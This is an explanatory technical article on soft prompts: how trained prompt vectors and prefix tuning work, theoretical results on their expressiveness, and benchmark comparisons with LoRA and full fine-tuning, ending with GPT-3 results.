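# Soft prompts: how trained prompt vectors work, and why deployed language model systems rarely use them

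## What a soft prompt is and how it is trained

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that a developer places in front of a language model's input to adapt the model to a task. Gradient descent finds the vectors from labelled examples, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The word "soft" distinguishes it from a text prompt, which consists of ordinary words and which researchers call a hard or discrete prompt. Several groups published versions of the idea in 2021. Developers then usually adapted a language model by retraining all of its weights for each task, which had just become impractical for the largest models. A soft prompt looked like a substitute that needed fewer resources. Soft prompts are nevertheless rare in products, and developers steer most deployed systems with written instructions, changes to the weights, or both.

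### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then replaces each token with its embedding, a row of numbers from a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each embedding has $e$ numbers, with $e = 4{,}096$ in T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model used in much of the early work. A text of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $e$ columns, and the rest of the model works only with this matrix.

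The matrix passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw on other positions. The layer multiplies the current vector at each position by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

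$$\text{attention}(q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $K$ and $V$ stack the keys and values of all the positions in view, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

In models that generate text from left to right, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The keys and values of text already processed therefore never change, and the software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes a prefill phase, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache, and a decode phase, in which it adds one key and one value per layer for each new token. A soft prompt affects the rest of the text only through attention, as later positions attend to the keys and values computed from its vectors.

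### System prompts, full fine-tuning and LoRA

A system prompt, one alternative to a soft prompt, is text that a developer places before the user's messages to set a deployed model's role, rules and context. It requires no training and is human-readable.

Full fine-tuning is further training that updates all of a model's weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as changing the original weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. The change $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as $\Phi_0$, so fine-tuning for each task produces another full-size model.

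The same paper introduced LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction of restricted form:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size found in OpenAI's GPT-3, a rank of 4 reduces the number of trained values from 151 million to 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, the developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the resulting model runs exactly as fast as the original. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, the guide to a software library that implements both LoRA and soft prompts, describes LoRA as the most common low-rank method.

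### Prompt tuning, step by step

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gives the simplest method for training a soft prompt. The method starts with a model whose weights $\theta$ are frozen and which assigns a probability $\Pr_\theta(Y \mid X)$ to an output text $Y$ given an input $X$. Classification tasks also take this form, because the model writes the label as a word or two.

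A text prompt puts extra tokens before $X$, and the vectors for those tokens come out of the embedding table, which belongs to $\theta$. Prompt tuning gives the prompt parameters of its own: a matrix $P$ with $p$ rows and $e$ columns. The model runs on the joined matrix $[P; X]$, which has $p + n$ rows. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target text,

$$L(P) = -\sum_{t} \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta\big(y_t \mid [P; X],\, y_{<t}\big),$$

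and each training step moves $P$ a little way against the gradient:

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Training leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged, but it still requires a backward pass through the frozen layers to compute the gradient for $P$.

The rows of $P$ can be any 4,096-dimensional vectors, whether or not they match the embedding of a word. The embedding table holds one such vector for each token, but the first layer multiplies whatever vectors it receives by its weight matrices, and no step checks whether they are rows of the table. Gradient descent can train a soft prompt because its vectors can change continuously, whereas a search over text prompts has to jump from one row of the table to another, and such jumps have no derivative. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) lists this freedom from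 the vocabulary as one of the two defining traits of soft prompts. The other is that the vectors keep the dimension of word embeddings.

Every text prompt of $p$ tokens is also one possible value of $P$, so the best soft prompt of a given length fits the training data at least as well as the best text prompt of the same length. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, therefore call trained embeddings strictly more expressive than a discrete prompt. However, training may not find the best $P$, and the fit may not carry over to new inputs.

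A soft prompt is small compared with the model it is trained for. Five vectors for T5-XXL contain $5 \times 4{,}096 = 20{,}480$ trained values. The model has about 11.1 billion frozen weights, more than half a million for every trained value. At four bytes per value, the prompt takes up 80 KiB, while Lester and colleagues put a copy of T5-XXL at 42 GiB. The figure of 20,480 is widely quoted, but it applies only to the five-vector case. Their main experiments used 100 vectors, which makes 409,600 values and a file of about 1.6 MB.

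Suppose a labelled example pairs the review "This movie was amazing!" with the target "positive", and that the review is five tokens long and the target is one. With a five-row $P$, the model receives a matrix of 10 rows and 4,096 columns. The forward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of being the first token of the answer. If "positive" gets 0.20, the loss is $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$.

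Backpropagation then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 20,480 entries of $P$. Suppose one entry is 0.150 and its derivative is 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.3, plain gradient descent changes that entry to $0.150 - 0.3 \times 0.04 = 0.138$. The same step updates the other entries of $P$ but leaves the rows for the review and the model's 11 billion weights unchanged. If the probability of "positive" on the next pass is 0.25, the loss has fallen to 1.39.

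A real run averages this over batches. Lester and colleagues used 32 examples per step for 30,000 steps, with the Adafactor optimiser, which rescales the plain gradient step. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has 9,427 training examples, so a run goes through them about a hundred times. The smallest dataset has 250 examples, and a run goes through those 3,840 times. The learning rate of 0.3 was unusually large, since they used 0.001 when they tuned the whole model. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, single out the large learning rate as important for good results.

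The frozen model in these experiments was a version of T5 that had been given extra training. Google had originally trained T5 to fill gaps in text, with special marker tokens to show where the gaps were, so its training targets always began with a marker. Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt alone would have trouble overriding the model's tendency to produce these markers. They therefore trained T5 to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 more steps, about a tenth of its original training, before freezing it. Without this extra training, the mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never learned to output a valid label, though the largest model still worked. The extra training is done only once, and the same frozen model can then be used for all later tasks.

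### Starting values and length

Lester and colleagues compared three ways to set the initial value of $P$. The first draws every number at random between −0.5 and 0.5. The second copies the embeddings of tokens sampled from the 5,000 most common in the vocabulary. The third, for classification tasks, uses the embeddings of the class labels, averaging the token embeddings when a label has several tokens and filling any remaining rows with sampled vocabulary. They expected a prompt containing the permitted answers to make the model more likely to produce one of them. Class labels worked best and random numbers worst. The gaps were large in the smaller models and disappeared in the 11-billion-parameter one.

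A developer who already has a decent text prompt can start training the soft prompt from it. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes how to tokenise the text, look up its embeddings, and use gradient descent to adjust the resulting vectors to reduce the loss. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), an early survey, already listed this approach as a separate category. A soft prompt trained on a related task can also serve as the starting point.

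Lester and colleagues tried prompt lengths $p$ of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most model sizes needed more than one vector to do well, but going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains. T5-XXL gave strong results even with a single vector, which has 4,096 trained numbers. The larger models got slightly worse past 100 vectors. A longer prompt also leaves less room for the input, because each vector takes up a position.

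These results suggest that prompt tuning tolerates a range of training choices, but they come mostly from the largest model. Li and colleagues describe prompt tuning as hard to get to converge and sensitive to the initialisation and learning rate, and much of the later work tries to make training more reliable. Some variants write $P$ as a product of two smaller matrices. Others pass it through a small network with a shortcut connection, or remove vectors that hurt performance.

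### Prefix tuning, P-tuning and P-tuning v2

Researchers sometimes use "prompt tuning" to refer to the whole family of methods. Lester and colleagues used it more narrowly, for a method that adds trained vectors only at the input layer. The related methods differ mainly in where they add the vectors.

Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang published some months earlier, trains vectors for every layer. Let $h_i$ stand for the activations of all layers at position $i$. Then

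$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position,} \\ \text{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\phi$ the frozen weights of the language model and $\theta$, in this paper's notation, the trained parameters. In terms of attention, each layer finds some extra keys and values at the front of its list. No token produced them and no earlier layer computed them; they come straight out of training.

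This takes more numbers per position. GPT-2 medium, one of the models Li and Liang used, has 24 layers, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per position. One prefix position therefore holds $2 \times 24 \times 1{,}024 = 49{,}152$ trained numbers, compared with 1,024 for an input-layer vector in the same model. The 250,000 parameters that Li and Liang report for a restaurant-description task correspond to about five positions.

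Li and Liang rank text prompts as the least expressive method, trained input embeddings as more expressive, and full prefixes as the most expressive. In a model that reads from left to right, a full prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt. The frozen layers compute the soft prompt's keys and values without using the input that follows, so these are the same for every request and a prefix could simply contain them. Some prefixes, however, can't be reproduced by any soft prompt. This limitation also appeared in practice, at least in a small model. When Li and Liang trained ten vectors only at the input layer of GPT-2 medium, it scored 62.2 on the restaurant task, compared with 69.7 for a full prefix, on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts.

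Lester and colleagues see an advantage in putting vectors only at the input, because the layers above can then adjust the representation of the task to the example at hand. This holds for T5's encoder, where positions attend in both directions, but not for the left-to-right models that dominate today.

Li and Liang found that training a prefix directly was unstable. They instead train a smaller matrix and a feedforward network that turns it into the prefix, and discard both once the prefix is finished. The prefix's initial values mattered most when training data were scarce. Starting from the activations of real words worked better than starting from random numbers, even when the words were unrelated to the task, such as "elephant", though relevant words such as "summarization" did slightly better.

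Performance improved with prefix length up to 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text, then dipped. Li and Liang attribute the dip to overfitting, since the training loss kept falling. Hu and colleagues saw a sharper drop in GPT-3 beyond 256 trained input embeddings, or beyond 32 positions when they trained vectors at every layer. They suspect that many artificial vectors push the input too far from the data the model was originally trained on. The two explanations are compatible, and neither group tested them against each other.

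*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces P-tuning, which adds trained vectors only at the input layer but spreads them around the input according to a template. To ask for a country's capital, for instance, the developer puts three trained vectors before the country's name, three between the name and the blank the model must fill, and three after the blank. Some templates also include an ordinary token as an anchor, such as a question mark after a hypothesis the model must judge.

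Liu and colleagues worried that gradient descent, which makes only small moves from its starting point, would get stuck among embeddings that training has already set far apart. They also thought that the vectors of one prompt should depend on each other. They therefore used a small recurrent network to generate all the vectors together, which the developer discards after training. They kept the model frozen when they tested its factual knowledge, but on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they trained the vectors and the model's weights together. The SuperGLUE results are therefore not evidence of how soft prompts perform on a frozen model.

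P-tuning v2 is closer to prefix tuning than to the original P-tuning. In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) place trained vectors in every layer, an idea they acknowledge is not new, because the input layer offers too few trainable numbers and influences the prediction too indirectly. An experiment with the 24-layer model BERT-large supports the second reason. For the same number of trained values, vectors in the later layers always did better than vectors in the early ones, and on one task layers 17 to 24 alone did almost as well as all 24. Simple classification worked best with prompts of fewer than 20 vectors, while labelling each word of a text worked best with around 100. P-tuning v2 also replaces the model's vocabulary output with a new, trained classification layer, so the model returns labels instead of text.

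| Method | Where the trained vectors enter | Extra network during training | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Before the input, at the input layer | None | Frozen |
| Prefix tuning | Before the input, as keys and values in every layer | Feedforward network, discarded afterwards | Frozen |
| P-tuning | Around the input, at the input layer, following a template | Recurrent network, discarded afterwards | Frozen in some experiments, trained in others |
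| P-tuning v2 | Before the input, in every layer | Optional | Frozen, with a new output layer |

### The case for soft prompts in 2021

The main argument for prompt tuning was that it made storage and serving easier. A company that fully fine-tuned T5-XXL for each of a hundred tasks would have to keep a hundred 42 GiB copies of the model, more than 4 TiB in all. With prompt tuning, it keeps one copy and a hundred small files, which total about 8 MB at five vectors per task and about 160 MB at a hundred.

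The other main argument for soft prompts was batching. Graphics processors work efficiently when they handle many requests at once with the same weights. If every task has its own model, requests for different tasks cannot share a batch, and a rarely used model sits idle between requests. With soft prompts, only the input differs between tasks, so the server can put the right $P$ in front of each request and run them all through one model together. Lester and Constant presented this mixing of tasks as a main advantage. The same method can efficiently combine several prompts for one task. The server copies the input once per prompt, runs the copies as one batch and takes a majority vote.

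Li and Liang extended the idea to individual users of a service, each of whom could have a prefix trained only on their own data. The operator could add or delete users by adding or deleting prefix files, and one user's data would not leak into another user's model. The operator could still process queries from different users in the same batch.

Soft prompts also had an advantage over text prompts when models accepted only short inputs, about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3. Lester and Constant estimated that a text prompt could typically hold fewer than 50 examples, whereas training could condense thousands or even millions into a soft prompt. On the benchmarks of the day, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning once the model was large enough.

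Most of this case compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning. The storage argument is very weak against LoRA, which appeared the same year. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred LoRA versions of GPT-3 need about 354 GB, of which 350 GB is the shared model, while a hundred fine-tuned copies need 35 TB. Batching was a better argument for soft prompts. Li and Liang claimed that no other lightweight method could process different users' requests together. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that this was not straightforward once a developer had merged $BA$ into the weights, but added that one could leave the matrices unmerged and pick the right pair for each request, with some added latency.

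## What theory says a soft prompt can and cannot do

Savings in storage and batching matter only if a few trained vectors can replace retrained weights. Li and Liang ranked text prompts, input-layer vectors and full prefixes only against one another. Later theoretical work compares them with changes to the weights, but the results seem to conflict. According to some theorems, there are hard limits on what a prompt can do, while according to others, a prompt can make a fixed model compute almost any function.

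### One attention head with one added vector

Take a single attention head with $p$ input tokens. Let $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ be the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The attention weights and the output at position $i$ are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{r=1}^{p} e^{s_{ir}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} A_{ij} v_j .$$

Now add one prefix vector, with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$. Position $i$ gives it the weight

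$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_{i0}}}{e^{s_{i0}} + Z_i}.$$

The scores among the input tokens stay the same, because they come from the same vectors and the same frozen matrices. Only the denominator grows, so every old weight shrinks by the same factor, $Z_i/(e^{s_{i0}} + Z_i) = 1 - a_i$. The new output is therefore

$$t_i' = a_i v_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} (1-a_i) A_{ij} v_j = a_i v_0 + (1-a_i)\, t_i .$$

Suppose a position gives three input tokens the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix then takes half of the attention. The weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6:3:1. The output moves halfway towards $v_0$, a vector that is the same for every input, so the input affects only how far the output moves.

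*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) concludes that a prefix can add a bias to an attention head's output and scale down the rest of that output, but can't change which input tokens the head attends to most. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the query and key matrices and therefore the attention scores $s_{ij}$. LoRA can too, if the developer applies it to those matrices.

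A prefix of $n$ vectors adds a weighted sum of $n$ values, so the bias can point anywhere in a space of up to $n$ dimensions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the split of attention among the prefix positions hardly varied with the input, which left most of that space unused. They suspect that each vector's two roles compete, because its key must attract attention while its value sets the direction of the bias.

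### Toy experiments

If a prefix only adds a bias, it should be able to bring out a skill the model already has but struggle to teach a new one. Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small transformers trained on lists of digits. They trained a single-layer, single-head model to sort ten digits into ascending order, then tried to adapt it to descending order. They trained other models on a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so without a prefix these models did each one about a quarter of the time.

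| Model | Trained on | Adapted to | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | Sorting up | Sorting down | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| 1 layer, 4 heads | Four tasks | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | Four tasks | Sorting up, then adding one | 93% | Not reported |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | Four tasks | Double histogram | 1% | Not reported |
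| 4 layers, 4 heads | Four tasks | Double histogram | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

In the double histogram task, the model replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A model needs only two layers and two heads to do this exactly, but none of the four training tasks involves counting.

The failure to reverse the sorting order follows closely from the derivation. The trained head attended to the smallest digits first, full fine-tuning made it attend to the largest first, and a prefix could not change that order. The double histogram result is harder to interpret. The LoRA that succeeded on this task had exactly as many trained values as a prefix of 12 vectors, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters. But Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feedforward layers, which left every query, key and value matrix unchanged, so frozen attention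 matrices alone can't explain why the prefix failed.

### What changes with several layers

In a deeper model, the output of one layer is the input to the next, so a bias in layer one can change the attention in layer two. Write $\mu$ for the prefix's value vector in layer one and $H$ for the product of the query and key matrices in layer two. Leaving out scaling, feedforward layers and normalisation, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ in layer two becomes

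$$a_i a_j\, \mu^\top H \mu + (1-a_i)a_j\, t_i^\top H \mu + a_i(1-a_j)\, \mu^\top H t_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\, t_i^\top H t_j .$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term can raise the score of any position whose content matches $\mu$, so a prefix can change the order in which layer two attends to the input. The prefix still can't change $H$, which determines how the content at one position is matched with the content at another. Full fine-tuning replaces $H$ with $H + \Delta H$, so it can alter that matching directly.

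This limit is weaker than the one for a single layer, and feedforward layers complicate it further. Petrov and colleagues softened their wording accordingly. In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, they called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and wrote that these methods cannot learn tasks that need new attention patterns. In the published abstract, they called the methods "potentially less expressive" and wrote that the methods might be unable to learn such tasks.

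### Theorems on universal approximation

The same paper also argues that soft prompts can be more powerful than text prompts. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model answers a one-token question with one token. There are $3^3 = 27$ possible rules for assigning answers to questions, and one-token text prompts can select at most three of them, one for each possible prompt. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single trained vector can select any of the 27. The vector has three entries, each holding the answer to one question, and the model looks up the entry for the question it is given.

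*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general result of this kind. It covers sequence-to-sequence functions whose output changes at most $L$ times as fast as their input. For any $L$ and any error $\epsilon > 0$, one transformer can approximate all of them to within $\epsilon$, given the right soft prompt for each. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and gives each function its own prompt. It then constructs a transformer that applies whichever function the prompt specifies.

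Even if an input and an output each consist of only two numbers rounded to one decimal place, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, and so $100^{100}$ possible functions. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) estimates that one earlier construction needs a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ neurons to memorise two short input-output pairs. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov objects that the weights in Wang and colleagues' construction depend on $\epsilon$, the allowed error. The model is not really fixed, because a smaller error requires a different and deeper one.

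*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, avoids this problem. They prove that a prefix on one attention head can approximate any continuous function whose inputs lie on a sphere. On a sphere, the dot product between a query and a key measures how close they are, so the head can work roughly like a nearest-neighbour lookup, with the prefix's keys marking sample points and its values holding the desired outputs. Greater accuracy requires a longer prefix but no change to the model. For functions of whole sequences, the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length.

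This is compatible with the limit on attention, because the construction works through the input tokens' attention to the prefix and doesn't need to change how they attend to one another. If the prefix receives nearly all of the attention, $t_i$ almost disappears from the output, leaving a mixture of prefix values that varies with the input. The limit on relative attention holds for any weights, while the universality theorems prove only that some suitable weights exist. Petrov and colleagues give an example of unsuitable weights, in which a feedforward layer multiplies everything by zero and no prefix can recover the lost information.

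*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. Hsu and Lai calculate the prompt by solving linear equations, and the layer then reproduces a standard statistical method that averages known values near the query. This prompt contains all the information about the function, whereas a developer who trains twenty vectors for a language model relies on the model's earlier training to have covered most of the task. We can therefore infer little from the proof about how well a short prompt can draw on what a model has already learned.

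Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on prompts. They construct small datasets that a single-layer transformer, under certain conditions, cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. The examples in these datasets share an input token, and the formula for $t_i'$ suggests why this matters. If two inputs end in the same token, the last position has the same query in both, so it splits its attention among the prefix vectors in the same proportions. The prefix then pulls both outputs towards the same point, which fails when the correct answers lie in incompatible directions.

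They also show that the number of prompt parameters a single-layer model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of examples it must memorise. With LoRA, a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples is enough. Since both bounds grow at the same rate, they don't establish on their own that LoRA needs fewer parameters.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, approach the question through the data on which a model was trained. They treat pretraining data as coming from many tasks $\tau$, each of which is a probability distribution over sequences. A model that minimises its average prediction error on such data behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It weighs the prediction for each task by how probable that task is, given the text so far:

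$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau .$$

A prompt adds evidence at the start of the text, which changes the probabilities of the tasks but can't add a task that was missing from the pretraining mixture. If the target is a single task that pretraining covered, some long enough sequence of ordinary tokens will make the model predict almost optimally. Genewein and colleagues find that prompting can fail when the target requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. It can also fail when the target is itself a mixture of tasks, because evidence usually concentrates probability on one task.

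One test of the account used small networks trained to predict coin flips, where each sequence came from a coin with a randomly chosen probability of heads. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal predictor for this mixture gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, no six-flip prompt gives exactly 0.2, since one head gives 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125. Even a prompt that came close would be weak evidence, so the next few flips would move the prediction away.

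A soft prompt of six trained vectors made both a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, predict this coin optimally. An exhaustive search found no six-token prompt that did as well. Each token was a coin flip with two possible values, while each vector had 128 adjustable numbers. Genewein and colleagues explain that vectors from outside the vocabulary can put more information into the network's internal state than any token sequence of the same length. But a long enough sequence of flips would also identify the coin.

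Soft prompts improved predictions for a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors. The best predictor starts at 0.5 and moves towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the flips come in. This requires a probability distribution with two peaks, but adding evidence to the original uniform distribution always produces a single peak. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer.

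The Bayesian argument covers only ordinary tokens, so for soft prompts the two-coin result is an experimental finding, not a theorem. Genewein and colleagues also found a case that the argument does not explain. They trained a soft prompt on sequences of 50 flips for an untrained transformer, which had no learned tasks to select from. With this prompt, the transformer predicted the two-coin mixture nearly optimally for 50 flips, but its accuracy fell rapidly after that.

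### The 2026 results on text prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) analyzes only text prompts. It proves that finding the best text prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle in a transformer so that a working prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Even a single question and answer can make the problem this hard. Because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, a search may still find good text prompts for ordinary tasks.

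The analysis also shows that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades and the average loss per token hardly changes. When the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the question has little influence, and the model tends to give the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. Making the prompt's length proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but only in some transformers. The thresholds depend on the model's weights, so the theorems don't give the lengths at which a particular model would have these problems.

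Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with text prompts of reasonable length. They contrast this with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset, but acknowledge that the settings are quite different, so the two results don't directly compare prompts on the same model. Short text prompts fade, but soft prompts may not, because a finite vocabulary limits how much attention a text token can attract, while a trained vector can be arbitrarily large, at least in a simplified model without normalisation.

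Yu and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for a prompt's performance to carry over to new inputs grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, their formula gives about 850,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that measured accuracy is within ten percentage points of true accuracy. This figure is far too high to serve as a working estimate because the guarantee covers every possible prompt and data source.

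### What the theorems can predict about a real model

The limit on relative attention applies to the first layer of any standard transformer, but most other predictions depend on weights that nobody has analysed in this way. Petrov says it is an open question whether models trained on internet text are universal approximators in his sense. His proofs also leave out normalisation layers and rounding errors, and they allow inputs of any size, although in practice normalisation limits their size.

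The toy experiments and the Bayesian account both support a more useful prediction, that soft prompts should work best when the model already has the necessary skills. This would fit Lester and colleagues' finding that prompt tuning caught up with full fine-tuning as models grew, if larger models have more skills to draw on. The prediction is hard to test, however, because no one has a list of the tasks a large model learned in pretraining. Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to tell what counts as new for such a model. If researchers judge whether a model had a skill only by whether the soft prompt worked, no result could count against the prediction.

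In 2023, Petrov and colleagues predicted that a model would fail to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated examples in the prompt. Petrov's thesis describes later work on Kalamang, a language with a single published grammar book. Tanzer and colleagues found in 2024 that large commercial models came close to human performance at translating Kalamang when given parts of the book, and a follow-up study found that the models relied mainly on the translated examples. The original prediction was too pessimistic, though the models may have combined general translation skills with the examples, which the theory would allow.

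The theorems also can't explain why developers prefer system prompts to soft prompts. Every text prompt is a special case of a soft prompt, so any limit on what soft prompts can express applies to system prompts too. Limited expressiveness could help explain a preference for LoRA over soft prompts, but the theorems don't show how large the difference between the two should be on the tasks developers care about.

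## Task performance compared with changing the weights

Published experiments differ widely on how much accuracy a developer loses by training a soft prompt instead of changing the weights, a question the theorems leave open. In 2021, Lester and colleagues found no loss with an 11-billion-parameter model, while Hu and colleagues found a loss of more than ten percentage points on one task with a model about sixteen times as large. In a 2026 comparison on small models, soft prompts scored higher than LoRA on most tasks.

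### Parity with full fine-tuning on T5

Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for five sizes of T5, with about 77 million, 248 million, 783 million, 2.8 billion and 11.1 billion parameters. They tested the prompts on the eight English tasks of SuperGLUE, which include BoolQ and a task that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. They trained a separate 100-vector prompt for each task and did each run three times. For comparison, they fully fine-tuned the same models, both on each task separately and on all eight together. The joint training gave the stronger baseline.

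Full fine-tuning outperformed soft prompts on the smaller models. The gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters, even when the comparison was a model fine-tuned on all the tasks together. With T5-XXL, five soft prompts trained for each task averaged 90.5 out of 100 on SuperGLUE, and a majority vote among the five raised the score to 91.3.

At that level, one method can't beat another by much on SuperGLUE. The T5-XXL prompts averaged 99.3% accuracy on a task with only 56 validation examples, where one answer changes the score by 1.8 percentage points, and 98.8% on a task with 100. Lester and colleagues also used the same validation examples to choose which version of each prompt to keep and to report its score, which tends to inflate scores slightly.

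Lester and colleagues also compared their soft prompts with published results for GPT-3, which had performed the same tasks from a text prompt containing a few examples. With a soft prompt, the 783-million-parameter T5 beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is weak evidence about the two kinds of prompt, because the models differ and the soft prompts were trained on the full training sets, the largest of which has about 100,000 examples. When Lester and colleagues gave GPT-3's text prompts to T5, it did far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size.

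### Inputs unlike the training data

Lester and colleagues expected soft prompts to handle unfamiliar inputs better than full fine-tuning, because a model can't memorise the quirks of a training set in frozen weights. They trained with both methods on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and then tested on six other question sets without further training. They scored the results by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. On SQuAD itself, soft prompts scored 94.8 and full fine-tuning 94.9. On TextbookQA, which draws its questions from textbooks, soft prompts scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3.

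The differences on the other five sets were much smaller. The soft prompt was ahead by 1.2 points on biomedical questions, 0.9 on exam questions and 0.4 on another set from Wikipedia. It was behind by 1.2 on questions about films and by 1.8 on DROP, which also uses Wikipedia. Its average lead over all six sets was 2.0 points, but without TextbookQA it was behind by 0.1. A second test used two collections of paraphrases. After training on pairs of questions from the website Quora, a soft prompt reached 76.3% on pairs of news sentences, against 73.1% for full fine-tuning. The two methods were about equal when trained on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions.

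The advantage does not seem to be specific to soft prompts. Hu and colleagues report results for WebNLG, a task in which the model turns a list of facts into sentences. Five of its topic categories appear only in the test set. On those five, a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 medium scored 27.7 on BLEU, prefix tuning 45.6 and LoRA 46.7. On the categories that did appear in training, full fine-tuning scored slightly higher than both. The advantage may therefore come from training few parameters, which LoRA also does.

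### The comparison on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues compared six ways of adapting the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three tasks. In WikiSQL, the model writes a database query that answers a question about a table. In MNLI, it decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In SAMSum, it summarizes chat conversations, and the researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The "trained input embeddings" in the table are a soft prompt of 264 vectors, eight of which come after the input instead of before it. The "trained layer prefixes" are close to prefix tuning. Adapters are small trained layers inserted between the frozen ones.

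| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | WikiSQL (accuracy, %) | MNLI (accuracy, %) | SAMSum (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Bias terms only | 14.2 | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| Trained input embeddings | 3.2 | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Trained layer prefixes | 20.2 | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Adapters | 7.1 | 71.9 | 89.8 | 53.0 |
| Adapters | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
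| LoRA | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

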